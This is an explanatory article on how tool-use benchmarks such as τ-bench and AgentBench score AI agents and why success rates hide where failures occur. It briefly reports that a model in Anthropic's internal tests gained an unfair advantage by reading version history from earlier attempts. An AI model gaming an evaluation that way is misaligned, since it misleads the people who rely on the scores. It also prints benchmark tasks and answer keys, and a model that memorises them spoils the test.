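# Tool-use benchmarks for AI agents: what τ-bench, AgentBench and BFCL measure, and why their scores do not show where an agent fails

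## How a tool-using agent works and how a benchmark scores it

A tool-use benchmark is a fixed set of tasks that tests whether a language model can complete them by calling software functions, such as those for looking up an order, querying a database or booking a flight. On its own, a language model only produces text, and its knowledge ends with its training data. Calling functions lets it fetch current information and change records. Three of the best-known benchmarks are τ-bench, which simulates customer service; AgentBench, which combines eight environments into one score; and the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL), which checks the function calls themselves. Most tool-use benchmarks report the share of tasks completed correctly, which doesn't show where the other runs went wrong.

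### Tool calls and the loop around them

A tool is a function that a developer makes available to a model. The model receives a written description of the function. OpenAI's *Function calling* guide lists the main parts of this description: a name, an explanation of when and how to use the function, and a schema of its parameters, which lists each input, its type and whether it is required. The description goes into the model's input as text, next to the developer's instructions and the user's message. Anthropic's *How tool use works* explains that the model never receives the function's code, only the description and, later, the result.

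To use a function, the model writes a tool call, a structured request containing the function's name and a value for each input. For a weather function, the call might be `get_weather` with the location "Paris". Software outside the model then reads the request, runs the function and adds the result to the conversation, where the model can read it. An identifier links each result to its call, since a model can issue several calls at once.

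An agent is a language model that calls tools in a loop. The software sends the model the tool descriptions and the user's message. If the reply contains tool calls, the software runs them, appends the results and sends the whole conversation back. The loop ends when the model replies without a tool call or stops for another reason, such as a length limit or a refusal. The usual pattern comes from ReAct, a 2023 method in which the model repeatedly reasons in writing, takes an action and observes the result. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais, 2026), a review of 27 papers on agent failures, describes this as still the dominant design.

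Xu (2026), in *AI Agent Systems*, gives the loop in symbols. At step $t$ the model $\pi_\theta$ receives an observation $o_t$ and whatever the system has retrieved from memory, $m_t$, and proposes an action:

$$\tilde{a}_t \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid o_t, m_t)$$

A validation step turns the proposal into an approved action $\hat{a}_t$, and running that action changes the environment from $\mathcal{E}_t$ to $\mathcal{E}_{t+1}$. The sign $\sim$ means that the action is drawn at random, so the same agent can pass a task on one run and fail it on another. Each step also starts from the environment the previous step left, so an early mistake can cause failures in later steps that would otherwise have succeeded.

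A run's trace is the full record of its messages, tool calls, tool results and final answer. Some authors call it a transcript or trajectory.

### One request in five stages

Suppose a customer of an online shop writes that she has moved, asks the shop to send order W1007 to 12 Mill Lane, Salem, Oregon 97301, and wants to know when it will arrive. The agent has three functions. `get_order_details` reads an order, `modify_pending_order_address` changes where an order will go, and `modify_user_address` changes the address in the customer's profile. (The names come from the online shop in τ²-bench, a successor to τ-bench. The customer and her order are invented.)

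The first stage is choosing a tool. The agent should look up the order and then change the order's address. Two of the functions have similar names and purposes, and the typical error is to pick the wrong one. If the agent calls `modify_user_address`, the function runs normally and the profile now shows Mill Lane, but the parcel still goes to the old house. *FAMA* (2026), a study of how agents fail in conversations with customers, describes a similar error, in which the agent processes a return when the customer wanted an exchange.

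Next the agent fills in the arguments, here the order number and the parts of the address. Errors of form, such as a missing field or text in place of a number, are easier to prevent than wrong values. OpenAI's strict mode, for example, forces every call to fit the schema. But a schema can't catch a wrong value of the right type. If the customer had left out her postcode, the agent could have made up a plausible one. According to Albayaydh and colleagues, models tend to do this when a request lacks a required value, whereas a person would ask for it.

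Execution happens outside the model, in the shop's software, which receives the call and tries to update the order. This typically fails because a server does not respond, but the software may also refuse the change because the order has already shipped. Anthropic's *Handle tool calls* advises developers to pass such errors back to the model, marked as errors, so that it can try again or tell the customer. Execution can fail because the server was down or because the agent sent it something unusable, so a failure alone does not show whether the agent made a mistake.

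The agent must then interpret the result. If the order record gives a dispatch date of 11 May and a delivery date of 14 May, an agent that mistakes the first for the second will tell the customer the wrong day. *FAMA* has a category for this error, in which a tool's output contains the necessary information but the agent extracts the wrong piece. Mistaking an error message for a success would also belong to this stage.

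The last stage is finishing the task. The customer asked for two things, and the typical error is to stop after one, by confirming the new address but never mentioning the delivery date. *APEX-Accounting* (2026) also lists the opposite error, in which the agent keeps repeating the same steps without ever stopping.

The first four stages recur with every call, so even this small errand passes through them at least twice. The division into five stages is a convention. *A Survey on Evaluation of LLM-based Agents* (Yehudai, Eden and colleagues, 2026) splits function calling into recognising the intent, selecting the function and mapping values to its parameters, all of which happen before anything runs. *SING* (2026), which deals with agents that must search for their tools, adds a discovery stage at the start. *ToolRobustBench* (2026) uses five axes that only partly match the stages above. Two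 studies that count "tool errors" may therefore be counting different things.

### What a benchmark adds

To turn the errand into a test, someone has to specify everything except the agent. The task is the request together with the criterion for success. The tools are the three functions. The starting state is the shop's database before the run, in which order W1007 exists, has not shipped and has the old address. The expected outcome is that the order has the new address, everything else is unchanged, and the reply contains 14 May. If the task is a conversation, the test also needs a customer, and a second language model commonly plays that part.

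Every run has to begin from a clean copy of the starting state, or changes made in one run can affect the next. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* reports that in some internal tests its model Claude gained an unfair advantage by reading the version history left by earlier attempts.

The harness is the software that gives the agent its instructions and tools, passes calls and results back and forth, and records the trace. Anthropic distinguishes the evaluation harness, which administers the test, from the agent harness, which turns a bare model into an agent. A score reflects the model and its harness together. If the harness cannot parse an otherwise correct call because of a stray bracket, the run fails and gets the same score as if the model had chosen the wrong function.

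The remaining part is the evaluator, the code or model that decides whether a run counts as a success.

### Four kinds of evaluator

Call matching compares the function, arguments and values in each of the agent's calls with those in accepted calls. The calls don't have to be run, so the benchmark doesn't need a working shop. A state check ignores the calls and compares the database after the run with the expected one. An answer check looks in the agent's final message for an expected word or number. A model acting as judge grades the answer, or the whole trace, against written criteria.

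According to *Agentic Tool Use in Large Language Models* (Hu, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), benchmarks first measured whether function calls were correct and later measured success in whole interactive tasks. This is roughly a shift from call matching to state checks. The two methods can give the same run different results. Four possible runs of the Mill Lane errand illustrate this, assuming that call matching requires exactly one address change with the correct arguments, the state check compares the final database, and the answer check looks for "14 May".

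| What happens in the run | Call matching | State check | Answer check |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent changes the profile address, not the order's, and answers "14 May" | rejects | rejects | accepts |
| The agent writes the correct call, the server fails, the agent does not retry and answers "14 May" | accepts | rejects | accepts |
| The agent changes the order's address correctly and answers "11 May" | accepts | accepts | rejects |
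| The agent sends a wrong postcode, corrects it with a second call and answers "14 May" | rejects | accepts | accepts |

The customer gets what she asked for only in the last run, and call matching rejects that run. Anthropic warns that it is often better to grade what an agent produced than the path it took, because agents regularly find valid routes that the test's designers did not foresee. A state check and an answer check together would judge all four runs correctly.

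That pair also misses some failures, because reading a record does not change the database. *MANTRA* (2026), which generates tests of whether agents follow company rules, includes a request to change the address on an order. The agent must look up the order and must not call the function that changes the address. An agent that refuses without looking up the order leaves the database in the same state as one that looks it up and then refuses. An evaluator has to read the trace to tell them apart, and *MANTRA* does this with one check that the agent called the lookup function and another that it did not call the address function.

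Answer checks can be too strict. One test that Anthropic examined expected 96.124991… and marked "96.12" as wrong. A judge model would probably accept that answer, and it can also grade things that have no exact answer, such as whether the agent explained a refusal clearly. But it can use only the information the benchmark provides, so a judge that receives only the conversation cannot detect the server failure in the second run of the table. Judges also cost more than code and can give different verdicts on the same run. Anthropic recommends calibrating them against human experts and letting them answer "Unknown" when they lack information.

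### From verdicts to a score

Whichever evaluator a benchmark uses, the standard summary is the end-to-end success rate. For $N$ runs, let $s_i$ be 1 if the evaluator accepts run $i$ and 0 if it rejects it. Then

$$\text{end-to-end success rate} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} s_i$$

If an agent attempts each of 50 tasks four times and 120 of the 200 runs are accepted, the rate is 60%. "End-to-end" means that only the final verdict counts. A run scores 0 whether the agent never finds the order or does everything correctly except read the date. Some benchmarks give partial credit, which Anthropic recommends for tasks with several components, because a support agent that identifies the problem and verifies the customer but fails to issue the refund is better than one that fails immediately. Partial credit shows how much of the task the agent completed, but not why it failed to complete the rest.

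### Symptom and cause

A symptom is the sign of failure that the evaluator detects, such as a wrong address in the database. The cause is the error that produced it, possibly many steps earlier. *Self-Evolving Agents Can Repair Failures but Struggle to Generalize from Them* (2026) reproduces the feedback from a failed ten-step run in a version of τ²-bench, on a task much like the Mill Lane one. The check on what the agent told the customer passed, but the database check failed, so the run scored 0. The feedback lists three expected calls, to change the order's address, the customer's address and an item in the order, and labels each one "MISSING/WRONG". The agent may have misread the order's status and never attempted the changes, or it may have attempted them with one wrong digit. The feedback is consistent with either error, and a developer would fix the two in quite different ways.

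A case from τ³-bench, the next version in the series, shows how far a failure's symptom can be from its cause. *Don't Just Trust Your Memory* (2026) follows an agent that carries notes from earlier runs. One note correctly states that the items in a pending order can change only once. At turn 26, the agent wrongly infers from it that other details, such as the address, can change several times. It then changes the address a second time, and the database check fails because the record is wrong. Neither the final database nor the offending call contains any trace of the inference that caused the error.

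Finding the cause is harder than finding the first mistake. *SING* assigns each failed run to the "earliest root cause that prevents task completion". The qualifier "that prevents task completion" matters because agents often recover from errors. The agent that corrected its postcode still succeeded. If that run had later failed over the delivery date, the postcode would have been the earliest error but would have had nothing to do with the failure. Calling a step the cause means claiming that the run would have succeeded if that step had gone right, but a trace records only what happened. The τ³-bench case at least allows a comparison, because the agent passed the same task when it ran without the notes. But the agent's actions are drawn at random, so a single pair of runs could differ by luck.

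## τ-bench: customer-service tasks scored by the final database

τ-bench tests whether an agent can do the work of a customer-service representative, who has to talk to a customer, follow company rules and change records in a database. The company Sierra released it in 2024, and Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2025), in *τ-bench*, describe its design and first results. The name is short for Tool-Agent-User. Most tool-use benchmarks of the time, including BFCL as it then was, gave the agent everything it needed in one opening instruction. In τ-bench the customer reveals things over the course of a conversation, and the agent has to ask for whatever is missing.

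### Two simulated companies

The benchmark simulates an online shop and an airline.

| | Retail | Airline |
|---|---|---|
| Records | 500 users, 50 products, 1,000 orders | 500 users, 300 flights, 2,000 reservations |
| Functions that change records | 7 | 6 |
| Other functions | 8 | 7 |
| Tasks | 115 | 50 |

The agent can read and change database records only by calling the functions. These are ordinary Python code, so the same call on the same database always has the same effect.

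The agent's instructions also contain a written policy. In the shop, the agent may modify or cancel a pending order only once, and may exchange an item only for another version of the same product. The airline's policy is more complicated. The number of free bags, for example, depends on the passenger's membership tier and the cabin.

Code enforces only some of these rules. If the agent enters a payment method that isn't in the customer's profile, the function returns an error and the agent can try again. But if the agent miscounts the free bags, the booking function accepts the wrong number and confirms the booking. The mistake may go unnoticed until the evaluator compares the databases.

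A 2023 version of GPT-4 simulates the customer. Its hidden instruction describes who the customer is, what she wants and how she talks. The simulator sees the conversation but not the agent's tool calls, and it ends the run by writing a stop marker. The agent may take at most 30 actions, counting both tool calls and messages. Yao and colleagues set the temperature, which controls how random the word choice is, to 0 for the agent and 1 for the simulator, so the same customer phrases her request differently from one run to the next.

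The final database can serve as the test only if each task has exactly one correct outcome. If an instruction didn't mention a payment method, the simulated customer might pick a credit card in one run and a gift card in another, and only one would match the expected database. To find such gaps, the researchers ran each draft task with GPT-4 Turbo, read the conversation and rewrote the instruction until they saw no ambiguity. They ran every retail task more than 40 times and checked those that the model rarely or never solved. They acknowledge that tuning the tasks on one model's behaviour may have introduced some bias.

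### Mei Davis returns a water bottle

In one retail task, the simulated customer is Mei Davis, who is in debt, sad and "very brief". She wants to return a water bottle and to exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions available. If she can have only the return or the exchange, she wants whichever saves her more money, but she also wants to know how much each would save.

The policy rules out doing both. Once the agent returns an item, the order's status changes to "return requested", and the agent may exchange items only if the status is "delivered". Mei doesn't know this rule, so the agent has to notice the conflict and then work out how much each option saves her. Returning the bottle refunds $54.04. For the exchange, the agent must look up the versions of the bed and the chair, find the cheapest of each and add up the price differences, which come to $41.64. The return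 saves her more, so the agent should tell her both figures, get her confirmation and return the bottle.

The answer key contains a single call, to `return_delivered_order_items`, with the order number, the bottle's item number and her credit card. It also contains two strings, "54.04" and "41.64". The evaluator uses them to compute a reward:

$$r = r_{\text{action}} \times r_{\text{output}}$$

The factor $r_{\text{action}}$ is 1 if the final database is identical to the expected one, and 0 otherwise. The factor $r_{\text{output}}$ is 1 if the agent's messages to the customer contain every required string. The reward multiplies the two, so a run has to pass both the state check and the answer check described in the previous section. The agent may look up any number of records, in any order.

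Different mistakes lead to $r = 0$. An agent that overlooks the policy and exchanges the bed and chair first can't then return the bottle, so the final database is wrong. An agent that returns the bottle but adds up the price differences incorrectly leaves the database correct but fails because "41.64" is missing. If the error is large enough to make the exchange seem the better deal, Mei will probably choose the exchange, and that one error will make both checks fail.

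Some unsuccessful runs also earn $r = 1$. Yao and colleagues say that a reward of 1 may be necessary for success but isn't sufficient. In their example, an agent issues the return without asking Mei to confirm it, which violates the policy but leaves exactly the expected database. A false statement can also satisfy the string check. An agent that told Mei the exchange would save $54.04 and the return $41.64 would pass, provided it still returned the bottle. An agent that does nothing passes any task where the database should stay unchanged and the key requires no strings. A reward of 1 is necessary for success only if the answer key is right, and later audits disputed the key for a number of tasks.

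The τ-bench paper defends its reward as fast to compute, objective and already hard enough for the models of the time to earn. It suggests that later versions could add a language model to check whether the agent followed particular rules.

### From one run to pass^k

A company that deploys such an agent will get the same kind of request thousands of times, so it matters whether the agent can solve a task repeatedly. To measure this, Yao and colleagues introduced pass^k (read "pass hat k"), the chance that an agent succeeds in all $k$ independent runs of a task, averaged over tasks.

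If the agent solves a task with probability $p$ on each run, the chance of $k$ successes in a row is $p^k$. Since $p$ is unknown, the researchers estimate $p^k$ from $n$ runs, of which $c$ succeeded. The obvious estimate, $(c/n)^k$, is too high on average when $k > 1$, because $x^k$ curves upwards, so a lucky sample raises the estimate by more than an equally unlucky one lowers it.

The remedy is to count groups of runs. There are $\binom{n}{k}$ ways to pick $k$ of the $n$ runs, and $\binom{c}{k}$ of these groups consist entirely of successes. Any particular group has a chance $p^k$ of being all successes, so the expected share of such groups is also $p^k$. Averaging this share over tasks gives the estimator:

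$$\text{pass}^k = \mathbb{E}_{\text{task}}\left[\binom{c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}\right]$$

Suppose an agent succeeds in 6 of 8 attempts at a task. For $k = 4$, there are 70 possible groups of four attempts, and 15 of them contain only successes, so the estimate is 15/70, or about 0.21. Simply raising the success rate to the fourth power would give $0.75^4$, or about 0.32.

An older measure, pass@k, is the chance that at least one of $k$ runs succeeds. It suits code generation, where a programmer can produce many attempts, run the unit tests and keep one that passes. For the agent with 6 successes in 8 runs, pass@4 is 1, because only two runs failed and any four must include a success. Yao and colleagues prefer pass^k for customer service because a customer whose refund went wrong gets no benefit from other runs that would have succeeded. The two measures are the same at $k = 1$, and both equal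 the end-to-end success rate if every task has the same number of runs.

pass^k can separate agents that have the same success rate. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, contrast an agent that always succeeds on a fixed 60% of tasks with one that succeeds 60% of the time on every task. Over ten tasks, the steady agent always solves the same six and never the other four, while for the erratic agent every run of every task is a gamble.

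| $k$ | Steady agent | Erratic agent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 60% |
| 2 | 60% | 36% |
| 4 | 60% | 13% |
| 8 | 60% | 1.7% |

A developer can use the steady agent for the six tasks it solves and send the other four to a person, but no such division works for the erratic agent. No agent with an average success rate of 60% can have a higher pass^k than the steady agent or a lower pass^k than the erratic one.

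GPT-4o, the strongest model in the original tests, fell between these extremes. It solved 61.2% of retail tasks on average, but its pass^8 was just under 25%. If it had been equally likely to solve every task, pass^8 would have been about 2%. So it must have solved some tasks almost every time, while its results on many others varied from run to run.

None of this shows which step failed. The steady agent might fail its four tasks because it chooses the wrong function, or because it chooses the right one but adds up prices incorrectly. Either way, its pass^k would be 60% at every $k$. A developer can tell from a low pass^k that the agent is erratic, but still has to find out what varies between the runs.

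### The scores of 2024

In the first results, GPT-4o solved 61.2% of retail tasks and 35.2% of airline tasks. Claude 3 Opus solved 44.2% and 34.7% respectively, GPT-3.5 Turbo 20.0% and 10.8%, and the open-weight Llama 3 70B about 15% in each domain. Later models have scored far higher, and Sierra has since released newer versions of the benchmark.

The format of the tool calls also affected the scores. Yao and colleagues ran the GPT models on the retail tasks with built-in function calling and again with a harness in which the model wrote its actions as plain text. The strongest models consistently scored higher with function calling. In the plain-text harness, models scored higher when they wrote out their reasoning before each action, as in ReAct.

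### Reading the failed runs

To find out why GPT-4o failed, the researchers had to read its traces. They took one run of each of the 115 retail tasks, and 40 of these runs had failed. Four failed because of a typo or an ambiguity in the simulated customer's instruction, which the researchers then corrected. They attributed the other 36 failures to the agent.

| What the agent got wrong | Failed runs | Share of the 36 |
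|---|---|---|
| An argument in a tool call | 12 | 33.3% |
| Information given to the customer | 8 | 22.2% |
| The decision about what to do | 9 | 25.0% |
| Part of the request left undone | 7 | 19.4% |

Wrong arguments and wrong information together make up about 55% of the failures. Yao and colleagues attribute both to difficulty in reasoning over a complex database. In one run, a customer wants to exchange a lamp for a less bright one, preferably with an AC adapter instead of a battery or USB power. Exactly one lamp in the inventory fits. The agent calls the right function but enters the number of a different lamp. The researchers attribute this to a failure to reason over the inventory, which happened before the agent wrote the call. In the five stages of the previous section, this would be an interpretation error that shows up as an argument-filling error.

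The wrong-information category is just as mixed. It includes agents that never give the customer the tracking number she asked for and agents that miscalculate a total. It also includes agents that quote a wrong price, which leads the customer to cancel or exchange something she would otherwise have kept. The database then ends up wrong even if the agent follows her instructions perfectly.

Most wrong decisions involve the policy. In one run, a customer wants to exchange "a couple of items". Under the policy, the agent can call the exchange function only once and must collect all the items first. GPT-4o exchanges one item immediately and then can't exchange the other. The researchers classified this failure by its cause, as a wrong decision, although a reader who looked only at the outcome would probably call it partial completion, since the customer got half of what she wanted. In a run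 they did count as partial completion, a customer wants to correct the address on all her orders, and the agent stops after checking one.

The simulated customers contributed to some of these failures. The customer with two items agreed to the single exchange because she didn't know the rule, and the customer with the lamp accepted the agent's suggestion without checking its features. Yao and colleagues hold the agent responsible and consider the customers' behavior realistic, since real customers don't know company policy either.

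The breakdown covers 36 runs of one model in one domain, and wrong arguments outnumber wrong decisions by only three runs, so the order of the categories could easily change in another sample. It still gives a developer something to work on. People had to read the traces to produce it, because all 36 runs had the same reward of 0.

A program can easily count the calls in which an agent uses an invented identifier, such as an order number that doesn't exist. GPT-4o made 0.46 such calls per retail task, compared with 2.08 for GPT-3.5 Turbo with function calling and 6.34 for GPT-3.5 Turbo when it wrote only its actions as text. These counts are a poor guide to which runs failed, because an agent that gets an error can look up the right identifier and continue. But they measure a single stage, and they differ far more between the models than a success rate can.

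The researchers also read failed runs in the airline domain to learn whether the simulated customer was to blame. They compared four versions of the simulated customer: a plain one, one that reasoned before each reply, and two in which a language model checked each reply before it went to the agent. In a sample of 50 failed runs for each version, they blamed the agent for between 88% and 98% of the failures and the simulated customer for no more than 4%. These results are difficult to reconcile with a later audit, cited by Rabanser and colleagues, that found errors in 24 of the 50 airline tasks. Someone who compares a trace with a faulty answer key can easily blame the agent for departing from the key.

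Locating errors by hand is also difficult and time-consuming because the traces are long and the rules complex, according to Sierra's public *tau-bench* code repository. Sierra therefore added a tool that uses a language model to read each failed run. The model first assigns the fault to the user, the agent or the environment, then classifies it as a wrong tool, a wrong argument, an unintended action or a goal only partly completed. Sierra warns that these labels can be inaccurate.

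### Taking away the policy

Yao and colleagues also ran an experiment that didn't require anyone to interpret a trace. They removed the policy from the agent's instructions, changed nothing else, and compared the success rates with and without it.

| | Retail, with policy | Retail, without | Airline, with policy | Airline, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 61.2% | 56.8% | 33.2% | 10.8% |
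| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 20.0% | 14.5% | 10.8% | 9.6% |

Without the policy, GPT-4o lost 4.4 percentage points in retail, or about 5 of the 115 tasks. The shop's rules are close to common sense, and the researchers conclude that the model mostly succeeded by using the functions in the obvious way, relying little on the policy. In the airline domain it lost 22.4 points, or two thirds of its successes. An airline's baggage rules are hard to guess, so GPT-4o must have been reading and applying the policy at least some of the time. GPT-3.5 Turbo lost almost nothing there, which the researchers explain by saying it couldn't handle the airline's rules even when it had them.

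Comparing the two conditions shows how much an agent's successes depend on the policy, which a single success rate can't show. The comparison doesn't explain the remaining failures. Even with the policy, GPT-4o failed about two thirds of the airline tasks. In those runs, it may have misapplied a rule, or it may have applied every rule correctly and then booked the wrong flight.

The small drop in the retail score may also understate how much the agent's behaviour changed. Without the policy, the agent isn't told to ask for confirmation before it changes an order. If it stops asking, it breaks the shop's rules more often, but the final database and the reward stay the same.

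### Reliability in four dimensions

On *TAU-bench Airline*, a leaderboard run by Princeton researchers, two models from early 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, are tied at 56%. Each score comes from a single run of the 50 tasks. The group has since paused adding models so that it can focus on measuring reliability. Rabanser and colleagues, also at Princeton, argue that a single average success rate leaves out most of what matters when a company decides whether to deploy an agent. They borrow four dimensions of reliability from fields such as aviation and nuclear power and divide them into twelve metrics.

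Fifteen models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 each attempted the 26 airline tasks without known errors and the tasks in GAIA five times under normal conditions. GAIA is a set of questions that require web browsing and work with files.

Consistency measures how alike repeated runs of a task are. Outcome consistency is the average of $(2q - 1)^2$ over all tasks, where $q$ is the share of successful runs on each task. A task that the agent always solves or always fails scores 1, and a task that it solves half the time scores 0. The steady agent described above scores 1. The erratic agent would score 0.04 if each task had a very large number of runs. With only five runs per task, scores tend to be higher, and an agent with a 50% chance of success on every run would average 0.2.

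Real agents differ in the same way as the imaginary pair. On the group's online dashboard, *Benchmark: τ-bench (airline, clean)*, one agent solves 59.2% of the tasks with an outcome consistency of 0.65, and another solves 56.2% with a consistency of 0.35. A third has a consistency of 0.69 but solves only 32.1%, so high consistency can also mean that an agent reliably fails. Other consistency metrics compare the cost of each run and the actions taken. Agents tended to use the same kinds of action each time but in a different order.

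Robustness is the success rate under altered conditions divided by the normal rate, capped at 1. Rabanser and colleagues reworded customers' requests, changed the format of dates and field names, and made some tool calls fail. Most models handled the failures and format changes well, but rewording the requests hurt some considerably.

To measure predictability, the researchers have the agent rate its confidence from 0 to 100 after each task and compare the ratings with the results. Safety covers how often an agent breaks rules and how much harm the violations could do. A language model checks the whole trace, so it can detect violations that the final database wouldn't show, such as a skipped identity check. The most common violation on τ-bench was charging or refunding the wrong amount. The overall reliability score leaves safety out, because averaging could hide the risk from an agent that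 behaves well 99% of the time and causes a disaster in the remaining 1%.

Accuracy rose steadily on both benchmarks over the two years the models span, but overall reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA.

These dimensions describe how an agent behaves over many runs. A stage is a step within one run, and an error at one stage can lower the score on any of the dimensions. For example, an agent that enters the wrong refund amount in two runs out of five scores lower on consistency. If it makes the error only when the customer words her request in an unusual way, it scores lower on robustness. It scores lower on predictability if it is confident that the amount was right, and on safety if the customer receives too much money. A developer who saw only the four scores couldn't infer that the problem was a single argument, because an agent that sometimes chooses the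 wrong function could get the same low scores.

The test with failing tool calls comes closest to examining a single stage, because it interferes only with execution. But its result is again a ratio of success rates for whole tasks, which doesn't show whether an agent misread the error message or understood it and gave up. The test may also be quite mild. It selects 20% of calls to fail, but in the published pseudocode the software around the tool retries each one up to three times, with a 30%, 50% and then 70% chance of recovery, before the agent sees an error. At those rates only about 2% of calls reach the agent as failures, which may partly explain why most models scored close to the maximum.

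Rabanser and colleagues list classifying failures, for instance into errors of perception, reasoning and action, as an open research question. They don't present their dimensions as a way to find causes.

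## AgentBench: eight environments combined into one score

AgentBench combines eight environments, including a Linux terminal and a card game, into a single overall score for each model. It came out in 2023, a year before τ-bench, when few researchers had compared language models as agents on more than one kind of task. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2023) tested 27 models on 1,091 tasks. Eight were commercial models such as GPT-4, and 19 had downloadable weights and at most 70 billion parameters. All 27 are long obsolete, but their results still show how much a combined score can hide.

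### What the agent does in each environment

The environments fall into three groups.

| Group | Environment | Test tasks | What the agent does | Metric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Operating system | 144 | Runs shell commands on an Ubuntu machine | Success rate |
| Code | Database | 300 | Writes SQL queries | Success rate |
| Code | Knowledge graph | 150 | Calls query functions on a large store of facts | F1 |
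| Game | Card game | 20 | Commands four fish in a battle against a simple program | 70% win rate, 30% damage done |
| Game | Lateral thinking puzzles | 50 | Asks yes-or-no questions to find the story behind a riddle | Share of key plot points found |
| Game | Household | 50 | Finds and moves objects in a house described in text | Success rate |
| Web | Shopping | 200 | Searches and clicks in a simulated shop | Match between purchase and request |
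| Web | Browsing | 177 | Chooses the next click, entry or selection on a recorded page | Share of steps correct |

The knowledge graph environment is the closest to current tool calling. The agent has seven named functions with arguments, such as `get_relations` and `get_neighbors`, and every question needs at least five calls. To find out who designed a certain kind of rocket engine, for example, the agent fetches the engines that burn kerosene and those with a gas-generator cycle, takes the intersection of the two sets, and looks up the designer. The terminal and database environments also resemble current practice, because coding agents now do much of their work through one general tool that runs whatever commands they write. The web shopping environment has two actions, search and click.

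The other four environments have less in common with tool use. In the household tasks, the environment lists the permitted actions at every turn and the agent copies one, so it has no arguments to fill in. In the card game, the agent returns a fish, a move and a target in a structured format, much like a tool call, but the difficulty is mostly strategic. The puzzles involve no tools, only a conversation with GPT-3.5 Turbo, which acts as host. In web browsing, each step starts from a page saved while a person was doing the task, so a mistake at one step doesn't affect the next. A small language model also narrows the page to ten candidate elements beforehand, and if it drops the right one, the agent can't get the step right.

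In 2023 the models wrote each action on these tasks as text in a prescribed format, and the harness parsed it. None of them used built-in function calling.

### From eight metrics to one number

A score of 60 means something different in almost every environment. In the household environment, it means the agent finished 60% of the tasks. In the knowledge graph environment, the score is F1, which balances the share of the agent's answers that are correct against the share of correct answers it found. An agent that names two of four correct entities and nothing else gets 0.67 for that question, so a score of 60 could come from many partly correct answers.

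Web shopping gives partial credit too. Suppose the request is for a queen-size bedspread set in redwood for under $70, and the benchmark records size and colour as the two options to match. An agent that buys the right size at the right price in the wrong colour earns two thirds of the reward. In web browsing, the score counts single steps, not completed tasks. GPT-4 scored 29.0 there, although according to Liu and colleagues even the best models completed fewer than 10% of the tasks.

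Liu and colleagues decided against a plain average because environments with generally high scores, such as web shopping, would dominate it. They first divide a model's score in each environment, $s_e$, by the average score of all 27 models in that environment, $\bar{s}_e$, and then take the mean:

$$\text{overall score} = \frac{1}{8}\sum_{e=1}^{8}\frac{s_e}{\bar{s}_e}$$

A model that scored exactly the average everywhere would get 1. GPT-4 got 4.01, the highest total in 2023.

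| Environment | GPT-4 | Average of 27 models | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operating system | 42.4 | 10.8 | 3.93 |
| Database | 32.0 | 13.0 | 2.46 |
| Knowledge graph | 58.8 | 13.9 | 4.23 |
| Card game | 74.5 | 12.0 | 6.21 |
| Puzzles | 16.6 | 3.5 | 4.74 |
| Household | 78.0 | 13.0 | 6.00 |
| Web shopping | 61.1 | 30.7 | 1.99 |
| Web browsing | 29.0 | 11.6 | 2.50 |

The ratios add up to 32.06, and dividing by eight gives GPT-4's overall score of 4.01. Its 16.6 in the puzzles contributed more than twice as much to that score as its 61.1 in web shopping.

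The division stops web shopping from dominating the total, but it gives the puzzles a very large weight. One extra point in the puzzles raises the total by $1/(8 \times 3.5)$, or about 0.036. One extra point in web shopping raises it by $1/(8 \times 30.7)$, or about 0.004, so a puzzle point counts almost nine times as much. The gap is wider per task, because there are 50 puzzles and 200 shopping requests. A fully solved puzzle adds about 0.07 to the total, and a perfect purchase adds 0.002. A model with perfect scores everywhere would reach about 10.1, with 3.6 from the puzzles and 0.4 from web shopping.

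The puzzles also rely on a language model for scoring more than any other environment does. GPT-3.5 Turbo answers the agent's questions and decides which plot points the agent has found. Liu and colleagues compared its judgements with human ones and considered them about as good for the main metric, but too lenient on two secondary metrics.

This weight is high because the models of 2023 were bad at the puzzles, where eleven of the 27 scored 0.0, and not because anyone judged puzzles to be especially important. Another set of models would have produced other weights. The weighting makes little difference among the strongest models, and a plain average would put the top five in the same order. It can matter a lot among weaker models. Two small ones, Vicuna 7B and Code Llama 13B, both have an overall score of 0.56, but their plain averages are 4.9 and 10.2. Vicuna's 6.4 points in the puzzles,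 where Code Llama scored nothing, more than made up for scoring 41.6 points lower in web shopping.

The weights have stayed fixed since then so later models can be compared with earlier ones. In the conference version of the paper, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2024) added Claude 3 Opus, which scored 3.11, and GLM-4, which scored 2.89. That version has 1,014 test tasks because it counts 100 web browsing tasks instead of 177.

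### Claude 2 and its predecessor

Anthropic's Claude 2 scored 2.49 overall and the older Claude 1.3 scored 2.44. Judged by these totals, the two versions were about equally good. The last column of the table below shows how much each environment adds to or subtracts from Claude 2's lead.

| Environment | Claude 2 | Claude 1.3 | Effect on the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operating system | 18.1 | 9.7 | +0.10 |
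| Database | 27.3 | 22.0 | +0.05 |
| Knowledge graph | 41.3 | 38.9 | +0.02 |
| Card game | 55.5 | 40.9 | +0.15 |
| Puzzles | 8.4 | 8.2 | +0.01 |
| Household | 54.0 | 58.0 | −0.04 |
| Web shopping | 61.4 | 55.7 | +0.02 |
| Web browsing | 0.0 | 25.0 | −0.27 |

(The column adds up to 0.04, not 0.05, because of rounding.)

Claude 2 beat Claude 1.3 in six of the eight environments and solved nearly twice as many terminal tasks, but it scored zero in web browsing, which cancelled most of its lead. A developer would have done better with Claude 2 for terminal work and Claude 1.3 for web browsing. The remaining gap of 0.05 in the overall score is smaller than what one solved puzzle adds, and each model attempted each task only once.

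Claude 2's score of 0.0 in web browsing is odd for a model this capable. Dolly 12B, which scored no more than 1.2 in any other environment, scored 9.0 there. Liu and colleagues don't mention Claude 2's zero in their discussion of the results. My best guess is a systematic mismatch, such as replies in a form the harness couldn't read. A later experiment makes this more plausible. In *What Do Agents Learn from Trajectory-SFT*, Gu, Li and colleagues (2026) reran six of the environments with the agent's actions renamed and everything else unchanged. GPT-4o mini scored 0 in web browsing with the original names and 16.5 with synonyms. But GPT-5 mini scored 0 whatever the actions were called, so the names don't explain every zero. Splitting the total into environments shows where Claude 2 failed, but finding out why requires other evidence.

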